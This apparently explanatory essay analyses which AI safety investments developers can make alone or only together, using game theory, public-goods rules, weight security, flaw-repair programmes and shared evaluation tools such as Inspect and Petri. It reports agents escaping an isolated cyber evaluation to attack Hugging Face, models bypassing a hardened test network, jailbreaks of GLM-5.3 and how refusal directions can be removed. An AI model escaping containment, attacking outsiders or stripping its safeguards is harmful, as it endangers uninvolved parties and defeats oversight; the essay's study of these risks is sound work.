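# Which safety investments reduce or require cooperation among AI developers

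## Why one developer's safety depends on the others, and how to sort the measures

A frontier developer is a company that trains artificial intelligence (AI) models at or near the highest capability of the day. Its safety investment is the money, computing power and staff time it spends to lower the risk from its systems, along with any delay it accepts for that purpose. Examples include testing a model for dangerous abilities before release, guarding it against theft, and holding back a product that failed its tests. The risks range from faults that hurt a product's own users, through misuse by criminals, to a loss of human control over a very capable system. A disaster from loss of control would harm people everywhere, including the staff and shareholders of companies that had done nothing to cause it.

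A developer's safety therefore depends on how careful its rivals are, as well as on its own precautions. But it pays for those precautions itself while competing with the same rivals for customers. Some safety investments are worth making whatever other developers do. Others are worth making only if rivals make them too, and some stop working as soon as one company drops out. Game theory and the economics of public goods offer ways to tell these cases apart.

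### Who competes, and why speed pays

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI are the three big American developers of general-purpose models. Meta, xAI and China's Alibaba compete with them. Within ten days in November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, Google released three Gemini 4 models, and OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026), a roundup of vendors' announcements. Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same price for these flagships, after Anthropic cut its price by a fifth. On an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis compiles from many benchmarks, Fable 5.2 leads only at its highest setting. One setting lower, the leading models tie at 62 points, as the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026). When the leading models are this close, a developer that spends an extra month on testing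 can lose its place at the top.

The value of that place is disputed. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, by three researchers then at OpenAI (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield 2019), applies the business literature on first-mover advantages to AI. The first company to build a product can patent it or keep it secret, win customers who then find it hard to switch, and get scarce hardware, data and researchers before others do. Being careful makes these advantages harder to win, because testing, cleaning up data and studying social effects take time and money. A safer product may also perform worse, as a self-driving car does under a speed limit, and a careful company will decline to build some lucrative products. The performance, time or money that a developer gives up for safety is its safety tax. A company that weighs only its returns will fund safety until the next dollar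 would bring in more elsewhere, and a race raises the return on money spent on speed.

Askell and colleagues concede that the first-mover advantage may be weak, and they present their argument as an analysis of the more pessimistic scenarios, in which it is at least moderate. Companies that come later can copy the pioneer's research, learn from its mistakes in the market and wait until the rules are clear, and some studies find that these benefits often outweigh those of being first. If AI is like that, developers have much less reason to cut corners. The race may also have no end point, and companies that only want to stay ahead have a reason to hurry for as long as the gaps are small. The near-tie of November 2026 fits that description. It also suggests that rivals close most leads quickly, which makes any one lead less valuable.

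In other industries, customers avoid dangerous goods, courts make sellers pay for harm, and regulators ban the worst products. Drug makers compete hard to reach the market quickly, yet they rarely race to the bottom on safety. Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, credit this to these three restraints, as Askell and colleagues do, because together they raise the lowest standard a company can get away with. Each restraint is weaker for AI. Buyers cannot judge how safe a neural network is, and even its developers only partly understand its decisions. Much of the harm falls on people who never bought the product. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so it may give the largest disasters too little weight. Regulators often lack the detailed technical knowledge they need, and a company that dislikes one country's rules can move to another. According to the *International AI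 Safety Report 2026* (2026), firms that invest heavily in reducing risk may fall behind firms that put speed first, and there is little evidence so far on how well leading developers' voluntary safety measures work over the long term.

Even a developer that understands the danger perfectly has a reason to go too fast. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) presents a model in which a catastrophe at any one developer destroys what all of them stand to gain, but a developer that speeds up counts only its own loss. With three equal developers, each counts a third of the hazard that its speed adds but keeps the whole benefit of arriving earlier. Gan calls the uncounted part the hazard externality. The developers in this model also ignore what the public stands to lose.

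If one developer shortens its safety tests, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, so the others have a reason to shorten their tests too. Once they all have, their relative positions are roughly the same as before, but their products are riskier. Economists call this a collective action problem, in which all the companies would be better off if all were careful, but each finds it better to be careless given what it expects the others to do.

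### The cooperation game

Here, a developer cooperates when it keeps to a level of safety, or shares something useful for safety, expecting its rivals to do the same. It defects when it lets its safety fall below that level. Firms can cooperate on safety while competing on everything else. *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (OpenAI, 2019), a short version of the argument for general readers, stresses that cooperating developers take precautions and keep competing.

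Askell and colleagues reduce the choice to a game between two developers, each of which either cooperates or defects. One developer's payoffs look like this:

| | Rival cooperates | Rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| Developer cooperates | a | b |
| Developer defects | c | d |

Each letter stands for an expected value, which already takes in the chance of an accident, the worth of market share and whatever else the developer cares about. Let p be the probability, in the developer's own estimate, that the rival will cooperate. Cooperating is then the better choice when

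p·a + (1 − p)·b > p·c + (1 − p)·d

which rearranges to

p(a − c) > (1 − p)(d − b).

On the left is what a developer gains by being careful next to a careful rival, weighted by the chance of having one. On the right is what it loses by being careful next to a careless rival, weighted by the chance of that. If a exceeds c and d exceeds b, both differences are positive, and cooperation pays whenever p is greater than

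p* = (d − b) / ((a − c) + (d − b)).

This p* is the trust threshold, the lowest probability of a rival cooperating at which it is worthwhile for a developer to cooperate. Game theorists call a game with these payoffs a stag hunt, after two hunters who can each catch a hare alone but need each other to catch a stag. It has two stable outcomes, one where both developers are careful and one where both are careless, and which one occurs depends on what each expects the other to do. The rival has its own threshold, based on its own payoffs, and the two will cooperate only if each thinks the other is likely enough to do so. A developer with a threshold of 0.3 can't secure cooperation from a rival with a threshold of 0.9 unless the rival is at least 90% sure that the developer will cooperate.

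The formula also shows what lies behind the five factors that Askell and colleagues identify as favourable to cooperation. High trust is simply a high p. Shared upside is a high a, meaning that mutual care is worth a lot. Low exposure means that a developer loses little by being careful when its rival is not, so that b is high. OpenAI's example is the European Union's rule on hazardous substances, which obliged electronics makers to switch to lead-free solder if they wanted to sell there. A maker that complied had little to fear from one that went on using lead. Low advantage is a low c. A manufacturer of USB connectors gains nothing by departing from the standard, because its plugs will not fit. Shared downside is a low d, as when an accident at one company damages the whole industry. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, the American nuclear industry set up and paid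 for the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, a private body that evaluates plants and circulates the results among the operators. (One footnote in the 2019 paper prints the directions for b and c the wrong way round. As the inequality shows, a higher b and a lower c favour cooperation.)

Trust and payoffs also affect each other. If a developer can show that it now gives up less by being careful, its rival has reason to raise its estimate of p, which makes the rival more likely to be careful too. That in turn gives the first developer more reason to trust the rival. Distrust can build in the same way. Askell and colleagues think some forgiveness could help, since a single misread action could otherwise cause trust to collapse.

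### What moves the threshold

In an invented example, a = 10, b = 0, c = 8 and d = 4, though only the differences between the numbers matter. Both developers prefer mutual care, worth 10, to mutual carelessness, worth 4. A developer that is careful alone gets 0, because it spends resources on safety, loses the lead and remains exposed to its rival's accidents. The threshold is 4/(2 + 4), or about 0.67, so a developer that thinks its rival is 60 per cent likely to be careful will cut corners, even though mutual care is its best outcome.

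Suppose somebody publishes a testing tool that is worth 2 to any careful developer, whatever the rival does. The tool raises a to 12 and b to 2, which lowers the threshold to 0.33. If the tool is worth 4, b rises to 4, the same as d, and the threshold is zero. A developer then doesn't have to trust its rival, because even if the rival is careless, the developer does as well by being careful as by being careless.

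A penalty works differently if it hits a developer only when that developer is careless and its rival is careful. Customers might impose such a penalty by leaving a careless company for a careful one. If the penalty lowers c by 3, the threshold drops to 4/(5 + 4), or 0.44. Further increases in the penalty lower the threshold by less and less. With c at zero the threshold is still 0.29, and no penalty of this kind can bring it to zero, because the penalty doesn't change d − b, the loss from being careful next to a careless rival. A regulator's fine on every careless developer lowers d as well as c, so it has exactly the same effect as a tool of the same value.

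| Change | a | b | c | d | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0.67 |
| Tool worth 2 to any careful developer | 12 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 0.33 |
| Tool worth 4 to any careful developer | 14 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| Penalty of 3 on a lone defector | 10 | 0 | 5 | 4 | 0.44 |
| Fine of 3 on every defector | 10 | 0 | 5 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Fine of 4 on every defector | 10 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

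A measure can therefore replace trust only if it closes the gap between b and d, by raising the payoff from lone caution or lowering the payoff from shared carelessness. Measures that change only a or c, such as a prize for mutual care, reduce how confident a developer must be that its rival will be careful, but the developer still needs some confidence.

All of this assumes that a exceeds c. If a developer does better by betraying a careful rival than by joining it, and d still exceeds b, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of trust is enough. For example, if c is 12 and the other payoffs stay the same, the formula gives a threshold of 2, which no probability can reach. Assurances between the companies are useless in this case, and only a change in the payoffs helps. A tool worth 3 would raise a to 13 and b to 3, which lowers the threshold to an achievable 0.5.

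With some payoffs, trust can also do harm. Suppose c exceeds a, but mutual carelessness is so dangerous that b exceeds d. Each developer then wants someone to be careful but prefers that it be the other developer. The more confident it is that its rival will be careful, the more attractive carelessness becomes. Askell and colleagues therefore treat these games, which they call anti-coordination games, separately from their five factors.

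Nobody knows which of these games the frontier developers are playing, and the answer may differ from one measure to the next. Public statements offer some evidence that company leaders prefer mutual restraint to an open race, which would put a above d. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) recounts that when Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called in September 2026 for slower growth of AI capabilities, Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. These statements provide little evidence about whether a is above c, because a developer that hoped to race on alone would equally welcome slower rivals.

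### Playing more than once, and against more than one rival

Developers interact repeatedly as they build new models, and this repetition can sustain cooperation even when c exceeds a. Take the prisoner's dilemma above, with a = 10, c = 12 and d = 4, and suppose that each developer stays careful until the other defects and is careless from then on. A developer that defects gains 2 at once and then loses 6 in every later round. If it gives each round a fraction w of the weight of the one before, staying careful is the better choice when w is at least (c − a)/(c − d), which is 2/8, or 0.25. Askell and colleagues conclude more generally that looking at a single round makes the problem seem harder than it is. Because defecting can bring retaliation and cooperating can bring further cooperation, a repeated prisoner's dilemma can come to resemble a stag hunt.

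This rescue depends on two conditions that AI may not meet. The first is that there will be another round. The weight w includes the chance that the game continues, and it shrinks if one developer might soon gain a decisive lead or if a disaster might end the contest. Askell and colleagues accept that very rapid progress would make the game more like one played once. The second condition is that each side can see what the other did. Askell and colleagues point out that companies can fall short on safety without meaning to, and that a vague agreement leaves no clear line between keeping it and breaking it. Fudenberg and Koh study two firms that repeatedly choose whether to advance, under a shared risk of disaster. In Gan's summary of their results, racing can continue forever if the risk is low but not if it is high, and hidden capabilities make a joint slowdown harder to maintain.

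Some evidence suggests that people respond to a rival in this way. In the laboratory race reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. Their choices varied with the opponent's earlier choices and with whether they were ahead or behind. The result supports the mechanism but doesn't show how strong it is in the industry, because a company's board has more information and far more at stake than a participant in an experiment.

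The two-player game also leaves out a difficulty that grows with the number of developers. In the first example, where the threshold for cooperating was 0.67, a developer would cooperate with a single rival it thought 80 per cent likely to be careful. Now suppose it has two such rivals, each acting independently, and one careless rival is enough to spoil the result. The chance that both are careful is 0.64, so the developer defects. How much a single careless developer can spoil depends on the kind of risk, and economists have a classification of these kinds.

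### How separate efforts combine

A public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can stop others from using. Clean air is the usual example. In *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues treat protection from AI disasters as a public good. They expect markets to supply too little of it, because a company that pays for safety cannot capture most of the benefit, and each company would like to benefit from the others' spending instead of paying itself, which economists call free-riding.

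Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two alternatives to economists' long-held assumption that the amount of a public good is the sum of everyone's contributions. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution determines the amount, and under the best-shot rule, the largest does. Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* illustrates all three rules with a city under attack. If the city's safety depends on the overall strength of one wall, all the builders' work adds up. If the enemy can climb over the wall at its lowest point, only the height there matters. If there are several walls one behind another, safety depends on the highest.

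Varian then works out who would do the building. Each person gains v from a system that works and bears a cost c for each unit of effort (this c is unrelated to the payoff c above). When efforts add up, or in the best-shot case, the person with the highest ratio of benefit to cost, v/c, does all the work and everyone else free-rides. In the weakest-link case, no one gains by building their own stretch of wall higher than the lowest stretch, so everyone matches the height chosen by the person with the lowest ratio.

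Free-riding is less of a problem for weakest-link goods than for the others, because nobody can rely on another's effort if his own failure is enough to bring down the whole system. Hirshleifer found that the shortfall in the public good tends to be much smaller under the weakest-link rule than under the sum rule, and larger under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested the prediction on people contributing in turn and strongly confirmed it. But the low level of free-riding is reassuring only if the parties are similar. In Varian's model, identical parties supply exactly the right amount of a weakest-link good. If effort burdens some parties more than others, the one it burdens most limits the whole group. Each newcomer raises the chance of including someone even worse placed, so adding participants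 makes a weakest-link system less reliable, though it makes a system more reliable when efforts add up.

AI safety includes goods of all three sorts, and Blomquist and colleagues give an example of each. Standards for assessing models are the sum of many contributions. A breakthrough in formal verification, the mathematical proof that a program behaves as specified, would be a best shot, because one group's success could serve everyone. Unsafe development anywhere can endanger people everywhere, which makes it a weakest-link problem. A single measure may fall under different rules at different stages. Inventing a safety technique is a best shot, but the technique protects the public from a given model only if that model's developer applies it.

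When any one developer could cause a disaster that harms everyone, the least careful developer can account for most of the danger. Suppose that three developers, A, B and C, run independent risks of causing such a disaster. A and B each avoid it with probability 0.99, and C with probability 0.80. The chance that all three avoid it is 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.80, or about 0.784. If A halves its risk, from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent, that chance rises to 0.788. If C halves its risk, from 20 per cent to 10 per cent, it rises to 0.882, a gain about 25 times as large. Even if A and B became perfectly safe, the chance could not exceed 0.80 unless C improved. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, only the lowest effort counts, whereas here A's effort still helps a little because the probabilities multiply. The overall risk also grows with the number of developers. If each avoids disaster with probability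 0.99, the chance that all of them do is 0.97 for three developers and 0.90 for ten.

The weakest-link case connects with the trust threshold because, in Varian's model, each party will match the other's effort up to its own limit. High effort by everyone and low effort by everyone can therefore both be stable, as in the stag hunt. Varian finds two ways to reach the better outcome. The parties can move in turn, each seeing what the last one did, so that the first knows the second will follow. Alternatively, the law can set a standard of due care and require damages only from those who fall short of it. Making a party pay for harm regardless of how careful it was does not in general produce the right amount of effort when the system needs everyone's. For AI, this means that visible conduct and a common benchmark can help even before anyone raises the penalties. However, neither raises the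 least willing party's effort beyond the point where more care stops being worthwhile for that party.

### Three questions for every measure

Blomquist and colleagues warn against wasting effort on negotiating international agreements over things that single organisations could do by themselves, or on pressing individual firms to do things that only work if states or firms act together. Asking three questions about each safety measure helps avoid both mistakes.

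In the game, when a is above c, a developer has reason to act alone once b is at least as high as d, because the trust threshold is then zero. The benefit may come from any source, including fewer faults, protected trade secrets or customers who will pay for reliability. Sometimes one party gains so much from a public good that it will supply the good even if nobody else contributes. The economist Mancur Olson called such a party a "privileged group", and Blomquist and colleagues suggest that powerful states may fit this description for some aspects of AI safety.

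Whether a safety measure lowers risk when rivals do not act depends on how developers' efforts combine. Better testing of a company's own product protects that product's users whatever other companies do. But for a weakest-link risk, which is set by the least careful developer, the same care may make almost no difference to the total. A developer's payoffs are not enough to determine whether a measure lowers risk, because they describe what the developer gains and leave out most of what the public stands to lose. A measure is standalone if a developer has reason to take it and it lowers risk whatever rivals do.

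Safety measures can be sorted by whether they last after cooperation ends. Developers may have to work together to write a testing tool, but this is one-time cooperation, because anyone can keep using the tool once it is published, even if the developers fall out. An agreement to exchange warnings about new attacks requires ongoing cooperation, because it is useful only while developers keep sending warnings. The difference is a matter of degree, since a published tool can go out of date as models change.

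The answers can differ for the same measure. A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and anyone who copies them has the model. Suppose developers A, B and C own equally capable models, and a criminal group has a 1 per cent chance of stealing the weights from A, 1 per cent from B and 20 per cent from C. A benefits from guarding its weights even if nobody else does, because they are among its most valuable property and its security measures will keep working after any agreement with B and C has lapsed. But a thief needs only one of the three models. If A makes theft from its own servers impossible, the chance that criminals obtain at least one of the models falls only from 21.6 per cent to 20.8 per cent. Most of the remaining risk comes from C's weak security, which A cannot improve without C's help.

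## Measures a developer can take alone

A developer can take several precautions without its rivals' cooperation, such as guarding its model weights. These mainly protect its own property, staff and customers. A developer can also fund work outside the company, such as fixing other people's software or screening buyers of dangerous materials. This work limits the damage that any harmful model can do, including one from a careless rival.

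### Protecting the developer's own systems

Most frontier developers sell access to a model over the internet and keep the weights on their own servers. Every request passes through those servers, so the developer can screen requests, ban users and withdraw the model. A thief who copies the weights escapes all of these controls. Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little after a theft, because someone who has the weights can often train the refusals away. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same points about open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Theft is worse than open release in that the public gets no use from the weights and may not know that the thief has them.

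To prevent theft of a model's weights, a developer can encrypt them, let very few people and programs read them, and require two employees to approve any export. It can also cap the rate at which data leaves the servers. A model with 320 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 640 gigabytes, so a thief held to 10 gigabytes a day would need 64 days to copy it, and the security team would have that long to notice. These measures mostly burden the developer's own researchers, who work with the weights every day and lose time to each extra approval.

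Isolating a test environment keeps a model from reaching real systems while testers study it. To measure hacking skill, testers let the model attempt attacks, often with its safeguards turned off. They therefore confine it to a simulated network with no route to the internet, give it no working passwords for anything outside, and log its actions. OpenAI's isolation failed in July 2026, when agents in a cyber evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported the next month that about 700 of roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had joined the attack.

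Even specialists can misconfigure a test environment. AISI built a simulated company network, Zero Energy, with outside security experts, but a misconfigured router let a model disguise its connections as internal ones and bypass the outer defences, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). That error was inside the simulation, but a similar one in the barrier between the simulation and the open internet could let a model out.

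Developers use new models internally before releasing them to customers, to write code, run experiments and handle internal data. If a developer tests a model only just before release, the model may already have damaged the company's code or taken unauthorised actions. Testing before internal use catches such behaviour while the model still has little access. But it delays the developer's own research, which may be harder to accept than a late product if the company expects the model to speed up work on its successor.

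Developers already have commercial and legal reasons to spend money on some security measures. Business customers who share confidential files often want evidence of good security before they sign. Insurers can charge a poorly defended company more, or refuse to cover it. A developer whose agents break into another company risks a lawsuit, and one whose model weights are stolen may have to compete with a cheap copy of its product. But insurance covers losses only up to a limit, and the victims of an attack with a stolen model may never learn whose model it was. A developer therefore has good reason to keep out commercial thieves but less reason to pay for defences that would stop a foreign intelligence service, even where theft by the intelligence service would do the public more harm.

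### Repairing the outside world first

One company's security can't stop another from training an equally capable model and releasing it carelessly. Fixing flaws in software made by others does offer some protection. Once users install a fix, attackers can no longer exploit that flaw against them, whether they rented, stole or downloaded their model. The fix also stays in place if AI developers later stop cooperating.

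A developer with a model that is good at finding software flaws can give it to defenders before anyone else. Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which could find unknown flaws and write working exploits, programs that use a flaw to break in. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 partners, including makers of widely used software, and kept it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that after a month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

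Repairs came much more slowly in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and Mythos Preview rated 6,202 of the flaws it found as high or critical. Reviewers, most of them at outside firms, checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,587 as real and 1,094 as serious. By late May, Anthropic had told maintainers about an estimated 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked for fewer reports because they needed time to write patches. By contrast, companies that used a publicly available Claude model on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

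The security writer Bruce Schneier distrusted the figures, complaining in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (Schneier on Security, 2026) that almost none of the flaws had patches and that Anthropic refused to release details. Five months into the project, VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted only 202 fixed findings in Anthropic's public ledger, across 113 projects. It also counted more withdrawn or duplicate findings than fixed ones, and so questioned Anthropic's claim that over 90 per cent of its findings are real. Anthropic says that the ledger covers only the flaws it has disclosed, and that human review limits how fast it can disclose them.

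The companies inside the programme seem to have gained. Mediafax's *Modelele AI chinezești aproape gratuite rivalizează cu cele americane de top* relays a summary of a paper that compares 13 large American participants with 267 Chinese technology firms, which Anthropic bars. The 13 disclosed about 120 per cent more flaws. The gain falls to about 40 per cent when the comparison is with 26 large firms outside China, and this figure is more believable because those firms are more like the participants. But Anthropic chose the participants, so even the lower figure may partly reflect which companies it picked. The freelance researchers who hunt flaws for rewards moved on to other companies' software, and those companies probably received some of the benefit.

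OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak, which TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* dates to June 2026. Organisations doing authorised security work apply for access to models with fewer restrictions. In August OpenAI added two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. It recommends Blue to most defenders for tasks such as finding flaws and analysing malicious software. Selected customers later received the more capable GPT-6 Cyber through Red. Security companies can also build the models into their own products after OpenAI has reviewed their plans, and CyberScoop's *OpenAI says Daybreak will expand to offer specialized cyber services* counted 16 large vendors among the partners. This reaches organisations that could never run such a model themselves. Another part of Daybreak, Patch the Planet, pairs open-source projects with the security firm Trail of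 Bits to help fix the flaws found. ITPro reported that more than 30 projects had joined, including Python and the data-transfer tool cURL.

Everyone who uses repaired software benefits, but only a few fund or do the repairs. *OpenAI Commits $1B to Put Daybreak AI in Defenders' Hands* (Mboizi, 2026) describes $1 billion in subsidised access, training and support, which OpenAI wants defenders to use within six months. Much of that is OpenAI's own product, so the real cost to the company is probably lower, and it may also win customers. Anthropic has a more direct interest, because its own infrastructure runs on many of the open-source projects it scans. Private returns like these explain why a single developer will fund work that also benefits its rivals for free. The volunteers who maintain the projects gain less, yet they must check each report and write each patch. A developer that pays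 only for finding flaws can leave them with more work than they can do.

Screening of DNA orders applies the same idea to biology. A model might help someone design a dangerous virus, but that person still needs physical DNA, which most laboratories order from specialist companies. Screening companies compare each ordered sequence with those of known pathogens and toxins, and check whether a customer ordering a match has a legitimate reason to want it. The check works the same way whichever model helped with the design, and an AI developer can pay for better screening software without any other developer's agreement. Screening does require cooperation or regulation among the DNA suppliers, because a refused customer can try one that doesn't screen. A buyer can also split a sequence across several orders, or alter it enough that a simple comparison misses it.

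### How much time a head start buys

Early access helps defenders most before attackers have a similar model. Rival developers of closed models may guard theirs against misuse, so the usual measure of the time available is how far open-weight models lag behind the best closed ones.

AISI tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, with five attempts at each, it did about as well as the best closed models of four months earlier. On a simulated 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got as far as a closed model released just under seven months before it. AISI gives the second result less weight because it rests on fewer tests. The research group Epoch AI looked at Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, and *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) placed it six to seven months behind the closed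 frontier. On general ability, Epoch AI puts the average lag since January 2026 at four months.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| AISI, internal tests | Open models of January to September 2025, hacking | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, short tasks | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 months |
| AISI, simulated networks | GLM-5.2, hacking | Just under 7 months |
| Lee and Barry | GLM-5.3, hacking | 6 to 7 months |
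| Epoch AI | Leading open models of 2026, general ability | 4 months |

The gap between open models and leading American ones varies with the difficulty of the task. On ExploitBench, a test built from 41 real flaws in the Chrome browser's engine, the open model Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent according to CAISI, the American government's model-testing centre, while The Decoder gives an average of about 76 per cent for the leading American models. In two simulated break-ins by the testing company Vals, which Mediafax also describes, an open DeepSeek model met 73 per cent of the objectives and a restricted OpenAI model met 81 per cent. An attempt cost $2 to $3 with the DeepSeek model and $17 to $46 with the OpenAI model, so an attacker can afford many more attempts with the slightly weaker model.

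Four to seven months is short compared with the time repairs take. By convention, whoever finds a flaw gives the software's maker up to 90 days to fix it before publishing, and waits about 45 days after a patch appears so that users can install it. A slow repair can therefore take 135 days. If open models catch up in four months (about 120 days), a flaw that takes the full 135 will still be unpatched on some machines even if a defender found it on the first day. If they take seven months, defenders have about 75 days to find the flaws that are slow to repair. Quick repairs fit more easily within these periods, and Anthropic puts the average time to patch a serious flaw at two weeks. However, only 75 of 530 had been patched, so that average may leave out the hardest cases.

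Publishing a patch can also help attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026) reports using GLM-5.3 to turn Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users into working attacks, for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Mythos Preview produced its first demonstration attack from a Windows patch in 31 minutes, according to Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026). Companies can rarely install patches that fast, since they have to test each one for crashes and often shut systems down. Attackers with such models could therefore exploit a flaw before many users have installed the fix.

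### Who sets the deadline

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 and held back the weights for two weeks while selected security partners tested it (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). It then let anyone download them, a little under five months after Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), written by researchers at Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai, reports that models with capabilities similar to Mythos Preview's have now arrived, and that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 per cent of simulated tests. Epoch AI's milder estimate, a lag of six to seven months, implies that GLM-5.3 had not yet reached the level of Mythos Preview. Z.ai defended the release on the grounds that smaller security teams and open-source programmers need strong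 tools too, according to the Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself against OpenAI's agents (The Next Web, *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*).

It is unclear how much the head start achieved. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued in early autumn that little had changed in the month after GLM-5.3's release, and that the world would have been more or less fine had Mythos Preview been open from the start. After a wave of critical flaws in late October, Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, largely stood by his view but admitted to being nervous about it. His argument has a gap, because defenders had spent nearly five months repairing software before GLM-5.3 was released, and they would not have had that time if Mythos Preview had been open in April. But if VulnCheck's low count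 of repairs is anywhere near complete, early access can't explain much of the calm after GLM-5.3's release.

The deadline also depends on rivals with closed models. In April 2026, two models, Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen. If OpenAI had released its model without safeguards, Anthropic's partners would have had almost no head start. They would also have lost their head start over anyone who stole the weights, so securing the weights protects the time that early access is meant to give them.

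Defences that hold against one generation of models may fail against the next. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time to break into Zero Energy, a hardened test network with no deliberately planted way in, while the newer GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. The median cost of a success fell from $429 with GPT-6 Astra to $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. The test left out human defenders and some standard protections, and the router error helped the models, so the British authorities warned against reading the result as proof that AI can break into any hardened organisation, Help Net Security reports. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. If open models continue to lag by four to seven months, they would reach similar skill between January and April 2027, though AISI cautions that past gaps may not predict future ones.

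A developer that secures its own systems and repairs other people's still doesn't have much protection if a rival loses control of a model. Hugging Face had no part in the test that led to the attack on it, and another developer's careful isolation of its own models would not have prevented that attack. Hardened software would slow down an escaped model that needed to break into other computers, but only if defenders had found the flaws it tried to use. Defenders can search for those flaws only with models that developers have shared with them. If the fastest developer keeps its newest model for internal use and then loses control of it, defenders will have prepared for a weaker model.

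## Shared safety tools and published research

A developer that has built a good safety test can keep it private or publish it. Publishing it requires one-time cooperation at most, but keeping it useful as models change takes continuing work, which has been hard to fund.

### How a shared tool reaches its users

In May 2024 AISI published Inspect, software for testing AI models. A tester describes a set of tasks, and Inspect gives them to a model, lets it use tools inside an isolated environment, scores the results and logs each step. That November AISI and two partners launched Inspect Evals, a library of ready-made tests that run on Inspect. According to AISI, Inspect had over 50 contributors at the time, including frontier developers and other countries' safety institutes, and more than 240 by June 2026. Arcadia Impact, the organisation that maintains the library, counted about 90 tests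 in September 2025, and by June 2026 there were more than 200.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, tried Inspect for three months and then gave up its own software, because Inspect had features that Apollo would have needed months to build. METR built its testing platform on top of Inspect, and the American centre CAISI based one of its hacking tests on a version from the library. These users are all evaluators or government bodies. Frontier developers have contributed code, but that doesn't show they test their own models with Inspect before release.

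The code is free, but a team also needs a safe place to run untrusted programs, a way to manage and log its calls to commercial models, and computing power for any models it hosts itself. AISI observed that every team attempting serious tests was building these things from scratch, and it published its own methods and some of the code in June 2026.

Petri, a tool Anthropic published in October 2025, helps researchers find misbehaviour that nobody has written a test for. A researcher writes a seed instruction, which briefly describes a scenario, such as a model holding private information that could clear someone of blame. An auditor model then plays the user and makes up any tool responses, while the target model replies over several turns. A judge model scores the conversation for traits such as deception. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes a first run on 14 frontier models with 111 seed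 instructions. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that it had used the tool on every Claude model from Claude Sonnet 4.5 onwards, and that AISI had made it a major part of its tests of whether models would sabotage AI research. Outside researchers also used it to assess the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, according to *Audit tools of the trade* (2026).

Anyone who adopts Petri has to supply the auditor and judge models. In a comparison in Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026), three judge models scored 362 conversations with each target model. A large company can easily afford that. But *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) notes that a weak auditor provokes fewer faults. A developer without a strong model of its own may therefore have to rent one from a rival, and it then depends on that rival continuing to sell access, even though the Petri software is public.

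A training method can spread without shared software. In direct preference optimisation, published in 2023, trainers collect pairs of answers, mark the better answer in each pair, and adjust the model's weights to make the better one more likely relative to the other. A developer needs only the published description, the pairs and some computing power. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to look for ways to make a model less inclined to seek power, and 95 per cent of the methods the agents tried used preference optimisation, mostly the direct form. The agents also used a finding from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, to help a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick it into ignoring its safety training. Researchers had shown in 2024 that one direction in a model's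 internal activity largely controls whether it refuses a request. The agents edited that direction to make the model safer, but anyone who holds the weights can use the same finding to remove the refusals.

### What wears out

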